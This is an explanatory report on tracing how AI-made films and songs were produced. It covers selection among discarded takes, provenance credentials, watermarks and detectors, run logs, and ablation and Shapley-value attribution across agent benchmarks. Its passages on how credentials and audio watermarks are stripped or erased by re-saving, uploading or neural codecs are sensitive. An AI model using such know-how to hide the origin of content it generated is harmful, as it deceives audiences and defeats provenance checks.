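The number of discarded takes affects how much a viewer can infer about a model from one good song. Suppose one music model produces a good take 7% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. Somebody posts a good song without naming the model, and either model is equally likely beforehand. If the song was the only take, it is about seven times as likely to have come from the better model. If it was the best of fourteen, it is only about 1.6 times as likely, because the better model would almost certainly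 have produced at least one good take in fourteen, but the worse model would have done so 64% of the time.

Real takes are not fully independent, because takes from the same request share its weaknesses. If half of all lyrics and style descriptions never yield a good take and the other half yield one 14% of the time, the average is still 7%, but fourteen takes from one randomly chosen request contain a good one only about 44% of the time. FABLE's fourteen takes came in three rounds, so its makers could change the style description between rounds. Changing a bad description can help more than making another dozen takes with it.

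Selection is much more powerful when a person or a model can apply it to each part separately. If half of all video takes are usable, a film of ten shots will come out right on the first attempt about one time in a thousand. Someone who keeps the good shots and regenerates the bad ones needs twenty takes on average. A video model that fails half the time can therefore produce a polished film, as long as somebody notices the failures.

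A failure rate of one half matches at least one earlier production. The creator of the AI film CTRL: Hunters reports in *Claude Skills to Help You Prompt Seedance 2.0 and Nano Banana Pro* that the film took 133 generations and that half of them were trash. In the Chinese trade press, TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026) calls this way of working an art of "drawing cards", after the mobile games in which players pay for a random card and try again if they don't like it.

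The same rate for FABLE may understate how many takes its makers discarded. They generated 107 Seedance takes for two versions with 46 and 49 shots, three of which the versions share, so they made little more than one take per shot. But the silhouettes needed no takes, and a single take can last 30 seconds, long enough to supply several shots. claudia.gallery also lists every Seedance take that came back and marks the ones in the film, which gives a better basis for measuring how reliable the video model was.

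## Tracing which tools were used

According to a claim about a self-portrait from July 2026, Claude Fable had refused to use video generators and had "synthesized its own voice". "Synthesized" could mean at least two things here. Claude may have written a program that computed the voice, or it may have sent sentences to a speech service and received a recording. People use the word for both. On mejba.me, a blogger writes that Claude Fable 5 "synthesized the voice in chunks" for a video, then explains that the script went to ElevenLabs, which voiced it with a clone of the blogger's voice.

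Six kinds of evidence can help to settle such a question. The strongest comes first:

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run log with tool calls | The maker | Which tools the model called, and with what requests | Omits work done outside the scaffold |
| Source code and dependency list | The maker, or anyone if it is public | What the program computes and what it borrows | May differ from the version behind the published file |
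| Service bills and network records | The maker and the service | That someone used a service, and when | Software on the maker's own computer leaves no trace here |
| Marks in the file | Anyone with the right detector | Whose tools generated or processed the file | Editing and uploading can destroy them |
| The model's documented outputs | Anyone | What the model cannot have produced directly | Doesn't identify what produced it instead |
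| The maker's own word | Anyone | What the maker is willing to state | Vagueness, mistakes and lies |

The order of the rows is a rule of thumb. For example, a valid credential from a speech company is better evidence than a log that somebody has trimmed. Outsiders usually have only the kinds of evidence in the last three rows.

### Starting from the outside

A maker's statement about how a demonstration was produced is stronger evidence when it is specific. "Claude made this" is compatible with almost any division of work, while "this Python file computes every sound" would be disproved by one borrowed recording. A model's own account of its methods belongs in the same row of the table as the maker's statement, because a language model can write a fluent description of how it made a voice whether or not it is true.

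A model's documented output types can help rule out what it produced. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that Claude does not natively generate audio or video. The voice in the self-portrait therefore came from a program, another model or a person. The documentation cannot show which, so the next step is to examine the file.

### How a signed credential records a chain of edits

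The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's history. Each record, called a manifest, has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are individual statements, for example that someone cropped a picture. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature lets software detect later tampering.

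Every manifest must include an assertion that lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding that ties the manifest to one particular file. The binding is usually a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes that changes if the bytes change.

The chain comes from what the standard calls ingredients. A parent ingredient is the earlier version of the same file, a component is a part such as one clip in a longer film, and an input is something that helped to make the file, such as a prompt. Suppose that every tool behind FABLE had supported the standard fully:

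1. GPT Image signs a still. The manifest contains a "created" action and the label "trained algorithmic media", which C2PA uses for the output of a generative model.
2. Seedance signs a moving shot and lists the still as an input.
3. The editing software signs the film and lists the shot and the song as components.

A viewer could then trace the finished file back to each generator. An editor may remove some assertions from an ingredient's manifest, for instance to protect someone's privacy, but has to leave a record of the removal. C2PA does not allow anyone to remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

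A valid signature doesn't make the signed statements true, as C2PA acknowledges. Validation checks whether the record is well formed and untampered, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted parties. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an AI-generated picture can carry a valid manifest that claims human authorship. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), this can happen when a user on a poorly secured system inserts false information while making the file and the software then signs it. The tamper check is also incomplete, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), because the standard exempts some positions in the file.

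*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) observes that a signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If a person recuts a film in software that doesn't follow the standard, and another program signs the result, the recut is missing from the chain.

In practice, credentials usually get lost. When The Decoder saved a video from OpenAI's Sora with the download button, the file kept its credentials, but saving the same video with a right-click and "Save as" lost them. In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, all eight social platforms stripped the credentials from an uploaded AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

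Platforms can also label content themselves, but they often don't. In a 2026 audit, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised labels. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. An investigator who finds a film on social media should therefore ask for the original file before drawing conclusions from a missing credential.

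C2PA's remedy for stripped manifests is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hide an identifier, called a watermark, in the picture or sound. If a platform strips the manifest, software can read the watermark and retrieve the copy.

### How a watermark gets into pictures and sound

The most widely used system is probably SynthID, from Google DeepMind. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain the version for pictures, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. It uses two trained networks. An encoder f makes slight changes to a finished image x, and a decoder g looks for those changes. Training aims to minimise

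E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

τ is a randomly chosen everyday edit, such as compression or a crop. The decoder should answer +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, even after the edit, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The constraint limits how different the marked image may look, where d measures the visible difference and ε is the most the engineers will accept. A larger ε would allow a mark that survives edits better, but people might start to notice it.

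The decoder outputs a score, so the engineers have to choose a threshold. They set it to produce a fixed rate of false alarms on unmarked images. In their published comparison the rate is 0.1%, or about 50 false alarms in 50,000 unmarked images. The encoder can also hide a message of several bits, which could identify the model or service used. A longer message is harder to hide and to recover.

The encoder works on the finished image, whichever model generated it, so other companies can easily adopt it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. OpenAI puts SynthID in supported audio and both SynthID and C2PA credentials in supported images.

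ElevenLabs uses SynthID for speech. Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* describes it as an inaudible pattern of sound that is different for every file and remains after trimming, speed changes and format conversion. ElevenLabs offers a free detector and reports a "high detection rate with a low false positive rate", but the announcement gives no figures.

*P2Mark* (2025) reports results for two other speech watermarks after compression to AAC, a common audio format. AudioSeal scored only 0.63, while WavMark stayed at 1.00. *DuraMark* (2026) found that existing watermarks generally survived ordinary compression, but WavMark failed against most neural codecs and vocoders. These are trained networks that rebuild speech from a compact description, and they may leave out the tiny details that carry the mark. Detection of DuraMark's own watermark stayed above 95% throughout.

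*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) adds that training a watermark to withstand one neural codec doesn't guarantee it will withstand another. None of these numbers can be used as estimates for SynthID, but they suggest that running a voice track through a second AI tool, which an honest editor might do to change the voice, could erase a watermark that had survived compression.

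An outsider with an unidentified voice also has to try several detectors. OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs all use SynthID, but OpenAI's tool looks only for signals from OpenAI. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the main detectors and found that OpenAI's accepted still images and audio but not video. To check a film, an investigator can extract the soundtrack and some frames and test them separately. The review also found that Google's detector missed a photo of a Google-generated image on a screen. It cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector failed on some of Meta's own images after cropping.

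### Detectors that need no watermark

Suno's song checker reads only the C2PA credentials that Suno attaches to new downloads, and the company says the checker is not a general AI detector. Songs downloaded before Suno began attaching credentials have none. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Shulman (2026) announced in August that Suno would adopt audio watermarks and fingerprinting within weeks, but again gave no detection figures.

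Other detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Many music models expand a compressed representation into a full waveform, which can leave regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* describes Quicksilver, a free browser extension that checks a song for such traces as it plays, concentrating on those left by Suno and Udio, another music generator.

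*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on human music and the output of ten generators. On clean tracks from generators represented in their training data, five detectors achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on AI and human music) of at least 99.5%. Two commercial services did much worse on a smaller sample. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of the AI tracks, and Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human tracks as AI.

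The results also changed a great deal with editing and with unfamiliar music:

| Detector | AI remixes of human music missed | AI tracks missed after MP3 | AI tracks missed after pitch or time change | Unfamiliar human music wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.3% | over 40% |
| AST | 4.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% | 20.2% |
| Deezer's method | 36.8% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
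| Ircam Amplify | 39.6% | 63.6% | 42.1% | no figure |

The streaming company Deezer's method relies on the regular peaks. Changing the pitch moves them, so the detector checks the wrong places. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) describes a newer detector that handles speed changes better. After a pitch shift, it still separates Suno and Udio songs from human music quite well, but its scores fall, so users may need to lower the threshold.

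The last column, which deserves more attention than the first three, covers songs that people uploaded to an online archive before 2010, well before these generators existed. ResNet18+Spec catches nearly every AI track, but it also flags over 40% of these human songs. On unfamiliar recordings, it is therefore less than two and a half times as likely to flag an AI-generated song as a human one. A positive result is a reason to investigate further, but it is not nearly enough evidence to accuse somebody of using Suno.

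### What a mark leaves out

If a detector correctly identified the song in FABLE as Suno's, that would confirm one row of the parts list. But S4a, the recording anabology rejected, would give the same result as S4b, the one anabology chose, and neither result would show that Claude wrote the lyric. OpenAI says its own tool does not identify who created the content or why. An early version of the C2PA standard had a field for the people or organisations behind each action, but C2PA has since removed it. Makers can still add this information in their own assertions, though it would be only as reliable as whoever entered it.

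Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic introduced under new EU labelling rules, comes closest to showing who wrote a script. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick. Someone with the key can later check whether the words in a passage match those picks.

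The watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it could in principle survive being spoken or sung, and an investigator could test an accurate transcript of a film's narration. A song lyric may be too short to give a clear result, and the watermark is sparse in code because code allows few free choices. Even a clear positive result would not show whether Claude wrote a script or heavily edited it. The detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as media outlets and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

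Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free checker for the credentials that Claude attaches to PNG, JPEG and SVG images. A credential means that Claude may have made or processed the file. If someone generates a picture elsewhere and has Claude convert it to PNG, the result could carry Claude's credential even though Claude drew none of it.

A missing mark does not show whether an AI tool was used. The tool may not have supported marking at the time, the clip may be too short, or an edit may have weakened the signal. Files a person records with a camera and microphone also lack AI marks, so human work and AI work stripped of its marks can give identical results in every detector mentioned here.

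### Bills, code and the run log

Someone with access to the maker's accounts can check the bills first. FABLE's API charges are good evidence that its makers used Seedance, but the charges don't include the 23 takes from an app. Services keep records too. Fletcher states that ElevenLabs can trace a clip to the user who generated it, so the company could probably settle a dispute about one of its own voices, but an outsider can't force it to.

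Network records show which addresses a computer contacted and when. Encryption normally hides what was requested, but a download from a speech company seconds before a voice file appears on the disk is persuasive evidence that the company's service produced the voice. Network records would not reveal Kogan's use of `say`, the Mac's built-in speech command, because it needs no outside service.

The source code would show which tools a demonstration used. A program's dependency list names the outside libraries it needs. A speech library in that list is an obvious lead but not proof, since programmers often leave unused libraries there. An investigator also has to search the code itself for recordings it loads, requests it sends and other programs it starts. The dependency list might not mention the macOS speech command `say`, for example, because it is a separate program.

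A good check is to run the code on a computer with no internet connection or speech software, then compare the result with the published soundtrack. If the program still produces speech, and contains no recordings or trained speech model, it must be computing the voice itself.

Code doesn't show who wrote it or what else the model tried. For that, an investigator needs the run log, the scaffold's record of what the model received, what it wrote and what each tool returned, in order. These three invented entries could all lie behind the phrase "synthesized its own voice":

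```
A   run    python voice.py                        -> voice.wav
B   run    say -o voice.aiff "This is my face."   -> voice.aiff
C   call   text_to_speech, voice "Old Harbour"    -> voice.mp3
```

Entry B shows a voice that Apple made, and entry C shows a speech service. Entry A is ambiguous because `voice.py` could compute a waveform or contact ElevenLabs, so the investigator also has to read that file. A complete log should include the file's contents from when Claude wrote it.

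The log also contains the instructions and feedback that people gave the model, which marks in a file don't preserve. FABLE's log could show whether the idea for the storybook came from anabology's brief or from Claude.

A log covers only what passed through the scaffold, so it would not show that a person later replaced the voice in an audio editor. A helper model's actions may be recorded in a separate log. Most logs are also plain text that their owner can alter. An investigator can guard against some of these problems by comparing the hash of the last file in the log with the hash of the maker's master copy, or by running the logged code again.

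### The voice in the self-portrait

The claim about the July self-portrait is too vague to be confirmed or rejected as it stands. The following evidence would support the strong reading, in which Claude's own program computed the voice:

- a complete log in which Claude writes the program and the scaffold runs it, with no call to a speech service or speech command;
- source code that builds the vowels and consonants from numbers, without recordings or a speech library;
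- an offline run of that code that reproduces the voice in the published film.

Other findings would show that Claude had called a ready-made voice:

- a speech request in the log, or a command such as `say` in the code, whose output matches the published voice;
- confirmation from a speech company that its service generated the clip;
- a positive result from the ElevenLabs or OpenAI detector on the extracted soundtrack, which would be strong evidence, though a false alarm is possible.

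The truth could also lie in between. A voice made like Kogan's chorus would be partly synthesised by its author's program and partly borrowed.

How the voice sounds is a weaker clue. Smooth, natural speech would make a ready-made voice more likely, because code synthesis handles the human voice badly. A robotic voice would point to code much less strongly, because many speech programs also sound robotic, and a maker may choose one for a film about a machine.

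Negative detector results would be weak evidence that a tool was not used in this film. Anthropic promised to mark output from launch only for models released on or after 2 August 2026 and added marking to earlier models later, so a file from July probably has no Claude mark. ElevenLabs first watermarked speech from free users, so a paying customer's clip from that summer might have no watermark either.

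The refusal of video generators needs separate evidence. A log without calls to a video generator would show that Claude didn't use one through that scaffold. To establish a refusal, the log would also have to show that a video generator was available or suggested and that Claude declined to use it. If the brief asked for a film made only with code, Claude was following instructions rather than refusing. A reader could check both halves of the claim from the log's opening instructions, its list of available tools, and the entries just before the voice file first appeared.

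## Measuring what each part contributed

A complete log could show whether a speech service voiced the July self-portrait, but not how much the voice mattered. The film might be nearly as good with captions instead. Measuring that requires remaking the film with one part changed. A removal test reruns the task without one component to see what the result loses. A substitution test replaces one component with another and keeps the rest the same.

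### Taking out the voice

"What It's Like To Be An LLM", a short film from March 2026, exists in versions with and without speech. Claude Code wrote the Python script that draws its frames. The first version runs for 47 seconds and shows its lines as text over a droning sound and bursts of digital noise. For the second, which runs for 79 seconds, the maker added Kokoro, a speech model small enough to run on a home computer, to speak 16 of the lines.

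The maker found the first version to be the kind of video people skip through. The second was the first of five such experiments to make the maker stop and listen. Lines that had seemed merely clever on the screen had a much stronger effect when a slow synthetic voice spoke them.

More than the voice changed between the two versions, so comparing them is not a clean removal test. The maker generated the recordings first, measured their lengths, and held each frame for as long as its line lasted plus a short pause, which made the second version slower. The background sound also dropped to 40% of its volume. The pauses may partly explain why the second version was judged better. The only judge was the maker, who knew which version was new and had just put work into it. Viewers would notice the voice, but each could rate just one version without knowing that the other exists.

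A cleaner test would mute the 16 recordings in the second version and leave everything else in place, much as Kogan's script leaves timed silences on a computer without a speech program. Comparing the muted version with the voiced one would show the effect of hearing the lines, and comparing it with the original would show the effect of the new timing and volume. Which of these effects counts as Kokoro's contribution depends on the purpose. The maker slowed the film down only because of the voice, so someone deciding whether to add speech to another film should count both.

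A removal test can also fail because the component never ran during the task. *MedicalHarness* describes a scaffold whose features can be switched off one at a time, including one that summarises old messages when the model's input fills up. On a short task the input never fills up, so switching the feature off changes nothing, however useful it would be on a long one. The experimenter has to check the log to confirm that the component ran. Another switch controls whether the model sees all its tools at once. When it is off, the model has to search for them, so the test replaces one way of presenting tools with another instead of removing a component.

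### Exchanging the language model

A music-video project on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, comes close to a substitution test. Its author had different language models invent a song, write the lyrics and storyboard a video, then used outside generators to render the results. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about complex order arising from simple rules, Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote from the perspective of a data centre buried in the Nevada desert, and GPT 5.1 wrote a duet with an imagined user. When the author later asked for whole albums, Gemini's album followed a VHS tape from its first playing to static, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten songs about thresholds, such as twilight and the edge of sleep.

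According to the author, the project measures disposition, meaning what a model chooses to say when free to choose, rather than capability. Every leading model could already write a coherent song and a usable storyboard, so they would all have scored the same on a test of that ability. The format also hides mistakes, because viewers tend to accept a strange transition in a music video as style. The author had tried video games first, but bugs made them unplayable, and the feedback needed to fix them would have changed each game from the model's own idea. The album prompt told the model to write about whatever it wanted, so there was no set target that a song could fail to meet.

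The design is well suited to studying disposition, because the lyrics are the language model's own text and no video generator could have chosen the VHS tape. But Claude's ten tracks are closer to one observation than to ten, because they all follow one album plan, and a plan about thresholds will produce ten songs about thresholds. This weakens the author's argument that a single song could be a fluke but ten tracks make a pattern. The author also knew which model had written what, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to help edit the essay that compares Claude with Gemini. Asking each model for twenty album plans, without rendering any of them, would be cheaper and more convincing.

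A test of capability would need a brief that a model can fail, such as telling a given story in three minutes so that viewers can follow it. Every model would get the same generators and the same number of takes, and raters would not know which model had written which video.

### When two parts depend on each other

Testing one part at a time becomes misleading when the parts affect each other. A two-by-two design handles this by making all four combinations of two changes. Suppose that someone makes a narrated film with an older or a better language model, and with or without a speech service. Blind raters score the films from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

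| | Captions only | Speech service |
|---|---|---|
| Older language model | 20 | 35 |
| Better language model | 45 | 80 |

Write v for the score, L for the better language model and S for the speech service, so that v(∅) = 20 is the baseline. On its own, the better model adds 25 points and the speech service adds 15. If those gains simply added up, the full system would score 60. It scores 80, and the extra 20 points are the interaction, the part of the result that appears only when both components are present:

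I = v(LS) − v(L) − v(S) + v(∅) = 80 − 45 − 35 + 20 = 20.

This could easily happen with a real film. A voice does little for a dull script and a lot for a good one.

In removal tests on the finished system, going back to the older language model lowers the score from 80 to 35, a loss of 45 points, and taking out the speech service lowers it from 80 to 45, a loss of 35. The losses sum to 80, although the whole gain over the baseline is only 60, because both include the same 20 points of interaction. The companies behind the two components could therefore each publish an honest removal test, and the contributions they claimed would add up to more than the entire improvement.

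Removal tests can also understate what a part contributed. Suppose a proofreading tool and a second language model each catch the same misspelt title, and fixing it raises a film's score from 20 to 50. Removing either one leaves the score at 50 because the other still catches the mistake, so the test shows a contribution of zero for each, even though removing both would lower the score by 30 points.

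The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the table, the better model multiplies the baseline score by 2.25 and the speech service multiplies it by 1.75. Multiplying the baseline by both gives 78.75, close to the full system's score of 80. Someone who expects improvements to multiply would therefore find hardly any interaction, so it is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

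### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game, divides the whole gain among the components. It adds them to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds at the moment it joins. Here there are only two orders:

| Order | Language model adds | Speech service adds | Total |
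|---|---|---|---|
| Language model first | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Speech service first | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 25 | 60 |

For a set N of n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) ],

where the sum covers every group G of components that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to that group. The first, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of G come before i.

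The values add up to the total gain because every order starts at the baseline and ends at the full system. With the language model first, the steps are (45 − 20) + (80 − 45) = 60, since the two 45s cancel. The same cancellation happens in any order and with any number of components, so averaging over the orders gives the same total. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses this property to explain why a bank's forecast changed when several inputs changed at once.

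The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable components must get equal shares, and a component that never changes any result must get nothing. Shares must also be additive, so if the film's score is a mark for pictures plus a mark for sound, each component's share of the score must equal its share of the picture mark plus its share of the sound mark.

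These conditions amount to splitting every joint effect evenly. Climate scientists had separately devised a method that gives each cause its own effect plus an equal share of any joint effects, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that a formula they had suspected was equivalent is the Shapley value. In the film, the language model gets its own 25 points plus half of the interaction, and the speech service gets its own 15 plus the other half. The even split is a convention. Someone could argue that the script made the voice worth hearing and should get all 20 points of the interaction, and rating more films would not prove them wrong. It is therefore sensible to publish the interaction, or all four scores, next to the Shapley values.

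The choice of baseline matters even more, because a part's contribution has no definite size until someone specifies what would have been there instead. Suppose the comparison had started from a free robotic voice instead of captions, and that films with this voice scored 30 with the older language model and 68 with the better one. The scores with the speech service remain 35 and 80. Although the finished film is the same, the Shapley value of the speech service falls from 25 to 8.5 and that of the language model rises from 35 to 41.5. The speech service now gets credit only for improving on the free voice.

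An exact calculation is also expensive, because it generally needs all 2ⁿ combinations of n components. A film with seven exchangeable parts would need 128 versions. At FABLE's listed cost of about $210 each, making every version once would cost nearly $27,000.

Shapley values also do not measure how much a system used each part. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) compares them with the preferences of a router that sends programming problems to 18 models. A model that the router rarely picks can still have a high Shapley value because it could have solved many of the problems. Shapley values and router preferences measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong.

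### Shapley values for working agents

Since 2025, several researchers have applied this method to agents. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into four roles: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small Llama 3 model in all four roles, then substituted a test model in every combination of roles, 16 in all. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test model, success on mathematics problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. Of this gain of 65.4 percentage points, action contributed 44.2, reasoning 13.1, reflection 4.2 and planning 3.8 (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). Action included using a calculator and a small search tool, so a model that did the planning and left the action to Llama would have gained very little.

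Yang and colleagues also tested how much the baseline matters by replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 on a set of robot tasks. The Shapley values changed, as expected. About 92% of pairs of test models kept their relative ranking in the reasoning role, but only 58% did in the reflection role, where 50% would be expected by chance.

Some parts have negative Shapley values, meaning that on average they make the agent worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold features, scoring the agent from 0 to 1. For a small Llama 3.1 model answering questions that require combining facts from several texts, access to tools had a value of +0.177 and instructions to plan had a value of −0.029. How the features interacted also depended on the language model. Adding self-criticism to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger Llama model's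 by the same amount.

Liu's results for arithmetic problems need more caution. The five Shapley values sum to 0.240, the agent's accuracy with everything switched on, so the same Llama model must have scored about zero with everything off. The model could probably do some schoolroom arithmetic, so the baseline may mostly reflect a failure to give answers in the required form. The tools would then get credit for arithmetic that the model could do under an ordinary prompt.

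Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applied the method to outside tools, which is closer to the case of a speech service. An agent running GPT-4o-mini answered questions with different subsets of its tools. To save money, Horovicz tested every subset that leaves out one tool but only a random half of the other subsets, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools instead of 256. With twenty tools, half of the subsets would still be over 500,000 runs, so sampling a fixed number of orders would scale better.

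The method correctly identified the calculator as important for arithmetic questions and gave low scores to an alarm clock and a hotel-booking tool. But its scores are based on how similar an answer is to the one the agent gives with all its tools, so they measure whether a tool changes the answer, not whether it improves it. A speech service that ruined a film could get a high score. Horovicz also notes that the method doesn't separately measure synergy between tools.

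### Varying the model and the scaffold

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a test framework called Corral to vary the model and the scaffold independently and so separate their contributions. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in each of two scaffolds and gave every combination the same tools. The tasks covered eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown compounds, and the study took more than 25,000 runs.

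They first used separate sets of questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain. Then they fitted a statistical model that predicted success on the tasks from those abilities, the task's domain and breadth, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the task's domain and breadth accounted for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5%, and its share stayed below 4% in all eight versions of the statistical model they tried.

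A factor's share of variance depends on how much the compared versions of it differ, so this result doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter. Corral's models ranged from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to a Claude model released more than a year later, while its two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Neither scaffold had a separate planner or a team of agents. Testing three nearly equal models in one bare scaffold and one elaborate scaffold could have produced the opposite result. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve.

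Corral also counts tools as part of the task's environment, so the 1.5% excludes their contribution. It would likewise exclude a speech service used in a film. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses in 41% of its runs, and the scaffolds did not try to repair them. A scaffold that caught such errors might have narrowed the gap between the models, so changing the scaffold could probably remove some of the difference that the analysis attributes to the models.

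In a separate experiment, they replaced the beginning of a run with steps from an earlier successful one. One or two borrowed steps improved the success rate on a fairly routine task, building a program to predict the properties of materials. On identifying compounds and planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when they received a nearly complete solution. The value of a hint in a demonstration may therefore depend greatly on the task and on how much work remained.

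Public leaderboards include far more scaffolds than Corral, but they rarely test every model in every scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38%, and particular pairings for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For such runs, the model's contribution can't be separated from the scaffold's using the data alone, so the split depends mostly on statistical assumptions. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, models accounted for 81%, scaffolds for 14%, and pairings for 5%. This result supports Corral's finding that the model matters most, but with only ten models and ten scaffolds, the plausible range for the scaffold's share is 2% to 39%.

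Each part's share also depends on what the total includes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variation on agent leaderboards to task difficulty, 26% to differences between benchmarks and 24% to leftover variation, which leaves less than a fifth for models, scaffolds and all their interactions. Bulut's 81% is a share of a different total, because Bulut separated out task difficulty first.

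### Who makes the decisions

A model's score can be high because the scaffold leaves it almost nothing to decide. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The task is to compile and submit a clean list of trade records from a simulated service that sometimes fails, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script that used no language model scored 96.8.

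Replacing the model with the script is a useful substitution test. It is easy to swap in something that clearly lacks the ability in question, and if the score barely changes, the score was not measuring that ability.

To find out what the models could do, they defined three levels of scaffolding:

| Level | The scaffold's work | The model's work |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Fetches every page, retries after failures, removes duplicates and totals, submits the list | Fills in a template |
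| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a failure |
| L2 | Passes on the model's requests | Everything else, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them |

They also replaced the original scorer, which mostly checked the form of a submission and gave an invented list of records the same score, 0.987, as the correct list. The new score compares the submitted records with the true ones and penalises both missing and wrong records. With this score at L2, eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

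A two-by-two experiment on one of the tasks, with seven models and five runs in each cell, separated the effects of the scaffold and the scorer. At L0, all seven models submitted exactly the same data, so neither scorer could distinguish between them. At L2, the original scorer produced different scores, but some of the differences were meaningless. It scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.948 and GPT-5 at 0.768 although both had submitted perfect data, and it scored Llama at 0.523 for a list with nothing correct in it. The scores separated good work from bad only when L2 was combined with the new scorer.

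L2, too, measures more than judgement. Llama collected about 83% of the records at L1, where the scaffold wrote the file, but submitted an empty list at L2. It scored zero because it failed to write out and submit a long list, so the score is little evidence of how it deals with a faulty service. L1 was meant to isolate how models deal with a faulty service and left them only one decision, whether to skip, but no model chose to skip in any of 120 runs.

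The levels apply fairly well to films. A production is near L0 if a skill chooses the layout, retries failed requests and joins the clips. It is near L2 if the language model writes its own drawing code, inspects the frames and decides when to stop. If a film made near L0 is good, most of its quality may come from the skill, and someone could check this by running the skill with a much weaker language model.

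### Repeated runs and error bars

All of these comparisons assume stable scores, but scores often vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, so either model could look far better than the other depending on the run.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran three models in two scaffolds ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, at two settings of randomness. The highest and lowest scores of an unchanged system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness to zero did not reduce this variation, because small numerical differences between runs remain, and one different word early on can change the rest of what the agent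 does.

To detect a true difference of δ between two systems with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each needs roughly

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each system, and a difference of 1 point takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

An interaction is harder to measure than a score because it combines the errors of four scores. Suppose the scores for repeated productions of the invented film have a standard deviation of 12 points, and someone makes nine films for each of the four combinations. Each average then has a standard error of 12/√9 = 4 points. The interaction's standard error is twice that, so the estimate of 20 has a 95% interval of about 4 to 36. The Shapley values have a standard error of 4, so their 95% intervals are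 about 27 to 43 points for the language model and 17 to 33 for the speech service, and even 36 films would not be enough to establish firmly which of the two contributed more.

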